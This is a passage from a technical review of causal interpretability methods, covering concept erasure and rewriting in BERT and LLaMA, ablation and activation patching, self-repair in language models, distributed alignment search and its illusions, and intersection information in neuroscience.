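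"Amnesic Probing" is best known for finding that probe accuracy did not track importance, with a rank correlation close to zero (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, and the result depends on how one measures importance. INLP removed 738 directions for grammatical relations and 22 for phrase ends, so the raw drops in the model's accuracy partly reflect the size of the edit. If the properties are ranked by how much more their removal reduced accuracy than random removal did, the same figures give a correlation of about 0.58, which is also compatible with chance. The phrase boundaries are better evidence than the near-zero correlation that probe accuracy can mislead.

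Elazar and colleagues also tested whether INLP had removed too much by supplying the correct label for the removed property and retraining the prediction step. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so INLP had probably removed other information along with the grammatical relations. Even full recovery wouldn't prove that INLP had removed only the intended property, because the retrained step can use the label to make up for unrelated damage.

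With the target word hidden, removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT began to predict "rotate" in place of "and", for example. Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number of noun or verb predictions rose from 200 to 3,982. A network that had lost part-of-speech information would be expected to make these mistakes, and general damage would not obviously produce them.

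*LEACE* later repeated the experiment for part of speech in BERT, editing one layer at a time and comparing INLP with a better erasure method, also called LEACE. After twenty rounds of INLP had removed 360 dimensions, a probe could still predict part of speech better than chance, while LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so where BERT appeared to use part of speech depended on the removal method.

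How much a model appears to use a property can depend on the method used to remove it. *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta. Prediction loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte of text to 1.73, whereas removing random directions had no measurable effect. An older method, SAL, which ignores correlations between activations, raised the loss to 3.24 bits, which is worse than the 2.90 bits from guessing by word-fragment frequency alone. Both methods make part of speech unreadable to linear probes, so the extra 1.5 bits under SAL most likely come from damage to other features. Using SAL alone would therefore have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech.

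### Rewriting a property

Instead of deleting a property, a researcher can switch its value to the opposite one. *MidSteer* (2026) distinguishes the two by their effect on the covariance between the activations and the property. Erasure makes this covariance zero, and switching reverses its sign. In the two-unit example, subtracting twice what LEACE subtracts reverses the sign and turns the plural (1, 2) into (1, 0), the activations of a singular noun with the same a. LEACE turns the same plural into (1, 1), which no input produces.

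AlterRep, an early method of this kind, reuses the probes from INLP. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, split an activation vector h into the part that the probes cannot read, h_N, and its components along the probes' directions w. If each w has length 1, the two edited versions are

h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |w · h| w  and  h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |w · h| w

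where the sum runs over the probes and α sets the strength. Every probe then gives the first answer for h⁺ and the second for h⁻, whatever the original activations were.

One study used AlterRep to test whether BERT respects the boundaries of relative clauses. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the main verb lies outside the clause "the officers love" and must agree with "skater". Editing BERT's representation to place the verb inside the clause should push BERT towards "are", to agree with "officers". The sentences used to train the edit had only past-tense verbs, which look the same for singular and plural subjects in those sentences, so the edit was unlikely to alter number directly. All layers of the tested BERT models carried information about clause boundaries, but the edits changed the verb as English grammar requires only in the middle layers. This test has an advantage over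 deletion because general damage would not be expected to favour the verb that fits the false boundary.

However, AlterRep uses the directions that INLP finds. With α = 1 and the single probe from the two-unit example, it changes (1, 2) to (2, 1), doubling the first activation, which depended only on a.

Other methods use a nonlinear probe. They follow the probe's gradient, which shows how each activation affects its output, and adjust the activations until the output flips to the opposite value. A limit ε on the change to any one activation keeps the edit small. The procedures come from work on fooling image classifiers. FGSM takes one step, PGD takes many, and AutoAttack combines several attacks.

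### Measuring completeness and selectivity

A flawed edit can fail to show whether the network uses a property. If the output does not change, the network may still be using traces of the property that the edit missed. Elazar and colleagues found such traces when they removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the target word visible. Probes on later layers still recovered it with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. If the output does change, the cause may be some other property that the edit disturbed. Kumar and colleagues argued in 2022 that much of the effect of such edits may come from damage to correlated properties.

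Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, replied that researchers can measure both faults. They train separate validation probes on data that played no part in designing the edit, then compare the probes' answers before and after it. Let d be the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. For a property with k possible values:

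- Completeness of a rewrite = 1 − d(answer after the edit, certainty of the new value)
- Completeness of an erasure = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] d(answer after the edit, equal probabilities)
- Selectivity = 1 − d(answers about another property before and after the edit) / m

Here m is the largest possible change. Selectivity in this sense differs from the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang measure with random tags. If a validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after an edit meant to make the noun plural, completeness is 0.9. If the edit was meant to erase number, the same probability gives a completeness of only 0.2. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an edit that changes nothing scores zero even though its selectivity is perfect.

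Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with sentences from Wikipedia. The target property was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy" in the opening example), and the property to leave alone was the number of the distracting noun ("keys"). They trained the validation probes on sentences chosen so that the two numbers were independent, because otherwise a probe for one could have relied on the other. The table gives results for the last layer, with each method at the strength where it was most reliable.

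| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear rewrite | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear rewrite | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear rewrite | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear rewrite | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

RLACE erases a property by searching for the subspace whose removal makes a competing linear probe perform worst. Canby and colleagues found that the nonlinear rewrites were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. They did not test LEACE.

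The large gap between INLP and AlterRep is surprising, since both used the same probes. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure itself causes the gap. A sentence about "boys" gives an example of BERT's activations for a plural subject, but no English sentence has a subject without number. Erased activations therefore resemble nothing in the validation probes' training data, just as LEACE's (1, 1) matches no input in the two-unit example.

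If so, the low scores don't show that the subject's number survived erasure. If a validation probe gave "singular" a 95% probability for every erased activation, its output would carry no information about the original number, but completeness would be 0.1. About 70% of the subjects in the test data were singular, and a probe that always gave "singular" a 70% probability would result in a completeness of 0.6. The comparison favours rewriting, but mainly because the result of a rewrite is easier to check.

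More reliable edits also tended to affect BERT's choice of verb more. At most settings, AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to nearly zero. Its larger effect compared with erasure is partly expected, because a perfect rewrite should make BERT choose the wrong verb every time, while a perfect erasure should leave it choosing at random.

These measurements only partly address the objection. Selectivity covers only the properties someone thought to check. Here that was one property, and even AlterRep changed its reading by more than a quarter of the maximum. Completeness depends on what the validation probe reads, which may differ from what the network uses. In the three-unit network, a validation probe could read A from h3, the unused copy. Flipping h3 would then score 1 for both completeness and selectivity without changing the output, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the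 network doesn't use A.

### Editing without a probe

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, avoid this mismatch by taking the direction of the edit from the network itself. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. Their method, Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI), increases the margin

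L = logit(target word) − logit(original word)

by repeatedly moving the activations a small step along the gradient of L. To make a singular subject plural, the target might be "are" and the original "is". In the last layer the gradient is simply the output weights for "are" minus those for "is". Both terms matter, since raising the score of "are" alone may raise that of "is" even more. Without the second term, completeness in Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 0.94 to 0.74.

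On the same kind of agreement sentences that Canby and colleagues used, HDMI's reliability in that model was 0.87, compared with 0.77 for AlterRep, 0.47 for PGD and 0.42 for FGSM. Its advantage over AlterRep came from selectivity (0.81 against 0.65), as the two methods' completeness was almost equal. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, HDMI scored 0.89, FGSM 0.61 and AlterRep 0.49. But on one construction from CausalGym, a collection of paired test sentences, HDMI scored lower than FGSM in Llama (0.63 against 0.96).

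In the three-unit network, the gradient of the output is 1 for h1 and 0 for the other units, so an edit like HDMI's would change h1 but not the unused copy. HDMI chooses the edit for its effect on the output, so a change in the output can't count as evidence that the network uses grammatical number. Khorasani and colleagues therefore evaluate the edited activations with validation probes and don't score the output. High completeness then means that pushing the model towards a plural verb also makes a probe classify the subject as plural.

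Even that is hard to interpret in the last layer, where they made most of their edits. The subject's number determines the correct verb form, so a validation probe there could be detecting the verb the model is about to produce. The same doubt applies to AlterRep's perfect completeness in BERT's last layer.

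## Ablating and swapping activations

To edit one property, a researcher first has to find it in the activations, and a mistake at that step makes the later results unreliable. A researcher can instead intervene on a component, such as a unit, an attention head or a whole layer, without knowing what its activations represent. Ablation replaces the component's activations with an uninformative value, and activation patching replaces them with those from another input. In both cases the researcher knows exactly what changed inside the network, but the resulting change in output is harder to interpret because it depends on the replacement and on how later parts of the network respond.

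### Scoring the change

The simplest score is the change in accuracy. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) silenced a small share of the channels in one layer of ResNet-50, an image network, choosing channels that contributed to the class "black widow". Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while accuracy on other classes hardly changed.

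Accuracy only registers changes in the network's top answer, so work on language models often uses the logit difference instead. A standard test is indirect object identification (IOI), with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", and the score is

m = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

A third score, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the whole output distribution p before the intervention with the distribution q after it:

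D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)]

Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1, and an ablation changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. Accuracy stays the same, the logit difference falls from 2.20 to 0.41, and the KL divergence is 0.33 bits. If the ablation instead moves half of each name's original probability to "them", the top answer becomes wrong, but the logit difference is still 2.20. The KL divergence is 1 bit. KL divergence reflects every change in the output probabilities, including changes that make the answer better.

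### The replacement value decides the answer

Zero ablation sets an activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on a randomly chosen input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, added a fourth option, the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ loss(output with the component set to a, original output) ]

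They find it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. None of the four replacements depends on the current input, so each removes everything the component carried about that input, but they can still give different results.

A redundant version of the three-unit network shows why. As before, h1 and h3 copy A and h2 copies B, but the output is now h1 OR h3, which is 1 if either unit is 1.

| Intervention | Output | Accuracy |
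|---|---|---|
| None | A | 1 |
| Set h1 to 0 | A, supplied by h3 | 1 |
| Set h1 to 1 | Always 1 | 0.5 |
| Replace h1 with a random bit | Always 1 half the time, otherwise A | 0.75 |
| Set h1 and h3 to 0 | Always 0 | 0.5 |

A researcher who used only zero ablation would conclude that h1 does nothing. The result of mean ablation depends on how the output unit computes OR. If it checks whether h1 + h3 exceeds a threshold, thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 work equally well on ordinary inputs, because the sum is always 0 or 2. Setting h1 to its mean of 0.5 makes the sum 0.5 when A is 0. The accuracy is then 0.5 with the lower threshold and 1 with the higher one, although the two networks behave identically on every input without ablation.

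Li and Janson explain such differences by separating deletion, which removes information the network needed, from spoofing, which inserts information that is false or conflicts with the rest of the network's activations. Replacing h1 with a random bit removes no information the network needs, because h3 still supplies A. All the errors come from spoofing, and they occur when A is 0 and the random bit is 1.

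The best constant for h1 is 0, which adds no loss. Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can give a lower loss than the best constant. This is because the loss from a random replacement is the average of the losses from the constants it can take, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest term. In the table, 0.75 is the average of 1 and 0.5.

The differences are large in real networks. Li and Janson ablated attention heads and other components of the language model GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation, 17.7% of that from resampling and 11.1% of that from zero ablation. They attribute most of the damage measured by the older methods to spoofing. Optimal ablation also agreed best with a more careful test that gives the component its activations on the same prompt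 with different names, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for resampling and 0.590 for zero ablation.

This makes optimal ablation a good estimate of what the network would lose without a component, but less suitable for testing whether the network uses that component. In the OR network, it assigns zero importance to each of h1 and h3, yet setting either unit to 1 changes the output whenever A is 0. Li and Janson treat spoofing as contamination, but here spoofing is the only evidence from a single-unit ablation that the output depends on h1.

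### Breaking a run and restoring one

In activation patching, the researcher chooses the input that supplies the replacement activation. Patching an activation from a run that gives the wrong answer into one that gives the right answer tests whether the original activation was necessary. The researcher can also patch from the correct run into the incorrect one. If this restores the right answer, the activation is sufficient, given everything else in the incorrect run.

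With redundancy, the two directions of patching give different results. In the OR network, let the working run have A = 1 and the broken run have A = 0. Patching a 0 into h1 in the working run leaves the output at 1, because h3 is still 1. Patching a 1 into h1 in the broken run changes the output to 1, so h1 is sufficient but not necessary. If the output were h1 AND h3, h1 would be necessary but not sufficient. A search that only patches working runs therefore misses both copies in the OR network, and a search that only patches broken runs misses both in the AND network.

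Which run counts as the working one can be a matter of convention. If a researcher studying the OR network wants an output of 0, the run with A = 0 is the working one, and patching a 1 into h1 breaks it. Patching in both directions is safer than relying on the labels.

### Self-repair in language models

GPT-2 small contains something close to the OR network. Three attention heads, known as name movers, help copy the right name to the output in the IOI task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the logit difference by only 0.28, from an original value of 2.57. Eight other heads act as backups. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

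In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The components of a transformer add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output contributes to the logit of the top answer. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when the researcher replaces the layer's output and lets the later layers recompute theirs.

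For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also depend on the missing output. When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads in layer 18, for example, those in layer 20 contributed more. Some later layers that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. At middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Chinchilla had these backups even though it was trained without dropout, an earlier explanation for why models learn them.

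The later layers in Chinchilla change their outputs after an ablation, whereas h3 in the OR network has the same value whether or not h1 is intact. Researchers call the change in Chinchilla self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct word's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found that self-repair was widespread but usually incomplete, and that it varied greatly from word to word, sometimes exceeding the head's direct contribution.

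Possibly 30% of the compensation came from the last normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the stream, so the step divides by a smaller number and everything that remains has a larger effect on the output. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in the last attention layer, where only normalisation could compensate. Zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct word even though the head had been increasing it.

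Researchers disagree about whether backups switch on when something is missing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components that seem to come to the rescue were opposing the missing signal all along, and that ablation merely releases the opposition. To test this they varied the strength of the intervention. Four language models judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. If such a neuron has activation a on a statement and a′ on its opposite, its activation at dose λ is

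a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 + λ (a − a′)/2

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it at the midpoint and −1 gives it the opposite statement's activation. A backup that switched on would respond little until some dose and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues found that the contributions of later components changed roughly in a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at other doses between 1 and −1 with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Of 81 components tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those had a negative γ, meaning they opposed the signal. Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth or falsity, so these proportions may not hold for other components. The response levelled off beyond a dose of −1. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response Ahmad and colleagues examined, far less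 than Rushing and Nanda's 30%, though the tasks and components differed.

The dose formula also helps explain the odd result of zero ablation in the OR network, because it shows that setting h1 to 0 applies a different dose depending on the input. When A is 1, the dose is −1, which is a complete reversal. When A is 0, the dose is 1, which is no intervention.

This kind of opposition also occurs without intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven families of language models, each layer in much of the network partly reverses what the previous layer added. Each layer also adjusts its correction to the size of the previous layer's contribution, so ablating a layer should also remove part of the correction. But the pattern was absent from GPT-2, where self-repair is especially well documented, so it can't fully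 explain self-repair.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, broke self-repair into parts that add up exactly. In the IOI task, some heads retrieve the correct name and others, called copy-suppression heads, push it back down. If D is the direct contribution lost by ablating retrieval heads, the drop in the logit difference is

H = D − R − B − N

where R is the reduction in copy suppression, B is the net response of all other components and N is the effect of normalisation. When they ablated ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from R and 0.51 from B. So both kinds of explanation seem to have some truth in them, though B can itself include released opposition.

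Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models of different sizes at the same loss, D = 0.5 logits. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, recovered about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost. The smallest model had much more copy suppression to release (1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the largest). For this circuit, the same ablation therefore underestimates the retrieval heads' direct contribution more in small models, but this may not hold for other tasks.

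A small effect from ablating one component is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use it. To address this, Gong and colleagues ablate a component twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the known main components, and see how much its effect grows. In the intact OR network, setting either h2 or h3 to 0 has no effect. After h1 has been set to 0, setting h3 to 0 lowers accuracy to 0.5, while setting h2 to 0 still has no effect.

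In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a documented backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when Gong and colleagues first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. The method requires a researcher to know the main components already, because GPT-2 small's 144 heads form far too many combinations to try.

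### Testing a hypothesis by swapping

Ablation shows that a component matters, but not what it represents. Researchers can test what it represents with interchange interventions, for which they predict a particular new output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y, stores S at some location and then adds z.

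A researcher runs the network on a base input, say (1, 2, 3), and on a source input, say (4, 5, 6), then replaces the activations at the location proposed for S in the base run with those from the source run. If that location represents S, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. General damage to the network is unlikely to produce 12, and a location that stored only x would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If the prediction holds for every pair of inputs, and the corresponding prediction holds for the location proposed for z, the algorithm is called a causal abstraction of the network.

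The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example in which a network is always right but fails this test. It computes x₁ AND x₂ with two hidden units:

u = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂  and  v = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

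The output is 1 if u + v exceeds 1, which happens only for the input (1, 1). The hypothesis is that u represents x₁ and v represents x₂. If we run the network on the base input (0, 1) but replace u with its value on the source input (1, 0), the hypothesized algorithm predicts 1 AND 1, which is 1. But u is now 0.45 and v is 0.5, so the sum is 0.95 and the network outputs 0. The network relies on the small weights that carry each input into the other unit.

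Over all pairs of inputs, this network's interchange accuracy is 81.25%. A network whose output was stuck at 0 would score 75%, because the algorithm predicts 0 in three-quarters of the cases. When the algorithm predicts 1, this network's output matches the prediction only a quarter of the time. Interchange accuracy should therefore be compared with a baseline, as a probe's accuracy should.

In the original three-unit network, the output equals h1, so swapping h1 makes the output match the source's A every time, for a score of 100%. Swapping the unused copy h3 has no effect, so the output matches the prediction only when the base and source have the same A, which is half the time. In the OR version, swapping h1 alone scores 75%, because the swap fails when the base has A = 1 and the source has A = 0. Swapping h1 and h3 together scores 100%. The test can therefore handle redundancy if someone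 thinks to swap the two units together.

### Distributed alignment search

A variable can be spread across units that also encode other variables. Suppose two units have activations A + C and A − C, where C is unrelated to A. Swapping either unit's activation changes C as well as A. To change only A, a researcher can swap the sum of the activations, which depends only on A, and keep their difference fixed.

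Distributed alignment search (DAS), which served as the comparison method in Emneby and colleagues' study of probes, learns what to swap. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes it as a search for a small subspace, a set of k directions in the activations. If these directions are the perpendicular, unit-length columns of a matrix R, the edited activations are

h′ = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_base)

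Training adjusts only R, not the network's weights, to make the output after each swap match the algorithm's prediction. The researcher then measures interchange accuracy on new pairs. In the two-unit example, R would be the single direction (1, 1)/√2. Swapping along this direction replaces the base's A with the source's and leaves the base's C unchanged.

DAS has the opposite weakness to a probe, since it may find a direction that controls the output but that the network does not normally use to produce it.

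### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2023. It is easy to reproduce by adding a fourth unit, h4, to the original three-unit network. Let h4 be 0 on every input and the output be h1 + 2·h4, so that h4 never affects an ordinary run.

The next swap is along the direction that combines h3 and h4 equally. If A is 0 in the base and 1 in the source, the two runs differ by 1 in h3 and by 0 in h4. The swap splits this difference evenly, so each unit moves by 0.5 and the output becomes 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1. If A is 1 in the base and 0 in the source, h4 becomes −0.5 and the output becomes 1 − 1 = 0. Both outputs match the predictions, so interchange accuracy is 100%, although the direction does not include h1, the only unit through which A normally affects the output. The swap works because the difference in h3, an unused copy of A, changes h4, a normally dormant unit that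 affects the output. Swapping h3 or h4 alone does not change the output.

Makelov and colleagues called such results interpretability illusions. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since it would also include explanations that seem intuitive and correct. They attributed the illusions Makelov's team had found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated the directions.

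The reply gives a good reason not to reject a direction merely because part of it has no effect downstream. If a network really uses h1, a direction that combines h1 with its unused copy h3 is a reasonable description of where A is stored. But the difficulty remains in the four-unit network, where the intervention controls the output but gives the wrong account of an ordinary run. That control may be all that someone interested in steering needs. Two checks would expose the wrong account. One is to swap only the part of the direction that affects the output, here h4, and see whether the effect survives. The other is to check whether the edited activations ever occur naturally. Here they don't, because h4 is never 0.5 on a real input. Both checks are harder in a large network, where later layers respond nonlinearly and the natural range of activations is uncertain.

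### Alignments that can fit anything

DAS assumes that a variable lies along straight directions. The theory of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and networks might store some variables in more complicated ways. A researcher could therefore replace R with any reversible function φ. They would apply φ to the activations, swap some of the resulting numbers, and apply the inverse of φ to convert the result back into activations.

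Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any reversible function, any algorithm that solves a task can be perfectly aligned with any network that solves it, which makes the test uninformative. The main assumptions are that the set of possible inputs is countable, that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, that every layer has activations that can produce each output, and that the algorithm's steps can fit the order of the network's layers. Since the activations identify the inputs, a sufficiently complicated φ can assign to each swap activations that make the later layers give the required answer. Mutual information was also useless for comparing layers because the activations identify the inputs.

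Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. One algorithm for IOI has a single internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. They aligned it with Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, using a reversible neural network as φ. With eight layers in φ, interchange accuracy on held-out examples was nearly perfect for the 410-million-parameter model at every stage of training, even at the start, when its weights were random. The model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

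In a second task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of inputs either both matched or both differed. With linear maps, accuracy fell in the third layer, which would suggest that the relevant variables are easier to find in earlier layers. The difference between layers disappeared with nonlinear maps.

Sutter and colleagues note that the theorem shows a perfect φ exists, but the φ in the proof amounts to extreme overfitting, and nothing guarantees that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The second task gives this caveat some support, since one algorithm, which copies the first input before computing the answer, stayed near 50% even with a nonlinear map. But the IOI result held on examples not used to train φ, so testing on new data is not a sufficient safeguard.

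Researchers usually respond by allowing only linear maps, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) does in its experiments. The theorem then no longer applies, but this restriction requires an assumption about how the network stores information. As with V, the class of readers in probing, a score means little unless the researcher reports the choice of φ. It also helps to compare the score with that of an untrained network of the same design. In Sutter and colleagues' results for the 410-million-parameter model, training greatly changed the score of a linear map but barely changed that of the eight-layer map, so only the linear score is evidence about what the model learned.

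### Networks with a known structure

Nobody knows independently which variables an ordinary network uses or where it represents them, so a method can locate a variable in the wrong place without anyone noticing. One solution is to test the method on a network built to use known variables in known places.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues do this with interchange intervention training. They choose an algorithm, assign each of its variables to a location in the network and train the network on swaps. The loss is

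Σ loss(algorithm's output after a swap, network's output after the same swap)

summed over pairs of base and source inputs. If the loss reaches zero, the network is guaranteed to have the chosen causal structure at the chosen locations. In the AND example, a single training step raised the weight of x₁ on u from 0.45 to about 0.50 and the weight of x₂ on v from 0.5 to about 0.55, with small changes to the output unit. Interchange accuracy rose from 81.25% to 100%. The network's answers to the four ordinary inputs did not change.

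The networks before and after this step are useful for testing other methods because they behave identically, but only the second has units that play the roles of x₁ and x₂. A method that gives the same result for both is missing the structure it is supposed to detect. On a larger scale, Geiger and colleagues used a task with four handwritten digits in a grid, where the top-left digit determines which of the others the network must report. The algorithm has a variable for each digit, so after successful training a researcher would know where a swap should change only the bottom-right digit, for example. Emneby and colleagues' small transformer offered a similar check on probes.

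The guarantee covers what the network uses at the assigned locations. Other units can still carry unused copies of the variable, as h3 does, so a probe that finds it elsewhere may be correct that it is decodable there. Training on swaps may also produce networks with less of the redundancy and self-repair that make ordinary language models hard to study. Failure on such a network is strong evidence against a method, but a method that succeeds may still fail on ordinary networks.

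## Measuring use in bits

Ablation and patching show whether a component affects the output, but they express its importance in accuracy or logits, which can't be compared with the number of bits a layer carries. A measure of use in bits would let a researcher say, for example, that a layer carries 3 bits about an image and that 1 of those bits affects the answer. Neuroscientists have developed such measures that need only observation. Other measures require an intervention, in which a researcher sets the cause at random and calculates how much information the effect carries about the cause.

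### Information about both the stimulus and the choice

In a typical experiment, an animal receives a stimulus S, a researcher records neural activity R, and the animal makes a choice C. The activity carries I(S; R) bits about the stimulus and I(R; C) bits about the choice. Even if both numbers are positive, the animal may not be using the activity's information about the stimulus to make its choice.

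Suppose each stimulus has one of two colours and one of two shapes, and an animal presses one of two levers with its left or right paw. The shape determines the lever, and a passing preference determines the paw. A neuron whose activity reflects the colour and the paw preference carries 1 bit about the stimulus and 1 bit about the response. The stimulus also carries 1 bit about the response. But the neuron's bit about the stimulus is the colour, which the animal ignores.

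Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, proposed a measure called intersection information that excludes such cases. They built it from partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two variables give about a third into four parts. For information about the choice, the decomposition is

I(C; (S, R)) = shared + unique to S + unique to R + complementary

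Shared information about C is available from either S or R alone, while unique information is available from only one of them. Complementary information requires both, as when S and R are independent fair bits and C is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree.

Mutual information doesn't determine the four parts, because it supplies only three equations. One is for the total, one is for I(S; C), which is the shared part plus the part unique to S, and one is for I(R; C). Pica and colleagues fill the gap with a definition by Bertschinger and colleagues:

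SI(C: {S; R}) = max over q of [ I_q(S; R) − I_q(S; R | C) ]

Here SI is the shared information about C, and the maximum runs over all joint distributions q that keep the observed relations between S and C and between R and C. The expression in brackets always equals the shared information minus the complementary information. The definition assumes that the shared information depends only on the two relations that q keeps, so it is the same for every q. The expression is therefore largest when the complementary information is zero, and its maximum equals the shared information.

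Shared information about the choice is still not enough. Suppose an animal responds only if a light is on and the animal is paying attention, and that each of these happens independently half the time. Let S be the light and R a neuron that signals attention. Each carries 0.31 bits about the response, and by the definition above all of this is shared, although R carries nothing about the light. Pica and colleagues therefore calculate a second quantity, the information about the stimulus that activity and choice share, and keep the smaller of the two:

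II(S; R; C) = min{ SI(C: {S; R}), SI(S: {R; C}) }

The second term can't exceed I(S; R), so it is zero in the attention example. Intersection information also can't exceed I(R; C) or I(S; C), and it is zero for the neuron that signals colour and paw preference.

### Intersection information in recorded neurons

Pica and colleagues applied the measure to 299 neurons in the touch cortex of rats that had learned to tell textures apart with their whiskers. Neuroscientists had long disagreed about whether the brain uses the exact timing of a neuron's electrical pulses, called spikes, or only their rate. Timing can carry information about a stimulus, but the neurons that receive the spikes may have no clock to measure it. Pica and colleagues split each neuron's activity into a timing feature and a rate feature that were almost uncorrelated. The table gives the averages in thousandths of a bit.

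| Feature | Information about the texture | Information about the choice | Intersection information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike timing | 9 | 16 | 7 |
| Spike rate | 8.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Rate and timing carried similar amounts of information about the texture. But about 80% of the texture information in timing was also information about the rat's choice, compared with about 30% for rate. This suggests that timing matters more to the rat's decision.

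The comparison was possible only because the rats made mistakes, which partly separated their choices from the stimulus. They chose correctly 76.9% of the time. If an animal never makes a mistake, C always matches S, and the formula reduces to I(S; R). Every neuron that carries information about the stimulus then appears to contribute all of it to the choice.

This matters when researchers compare stages of learning, because errors become rarer as an animal improves. Panniello, Gillon and colleagues (2024), in *Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex*, recorded neurons in the touch cortex of eight mice as they learned to lick for water when a pole stood in one position and not in another. By the last stage, between 51% and 60% of the neurons, depending on depth, carried significant intersection information. In those neurons, it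 made up more than 75% of the information about the pole. Intersection information still rose when Panniello and colleagues repeated the analysis on trials selected so that the mice were right 75% of the time at every stage, so more accurate behaviour can't explain the whole increase. But the result doesn't show that half of the neurons help to produce the lick, since many could carry copies of a signal that only a few pass on.

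Intersection information is more useful when a region encodes two signals equally well but only one of them is related to behaviour. In *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025) showed 30 people a sequence of twelve dots and asked them to estimate the average position of the source. Halfway through, participants had to judge whether the source lay to the left or right. Later dots that contradicted this judgement had less influence on the final estimate. Magnetic recordings from the scalp suggested that the parietal cortex still encoded those dots precisely, but that this information contributed less to the estimate. The researchers could not have distinguished weak encoding from weak use by studying behaviour alone, because both produce the same bias.

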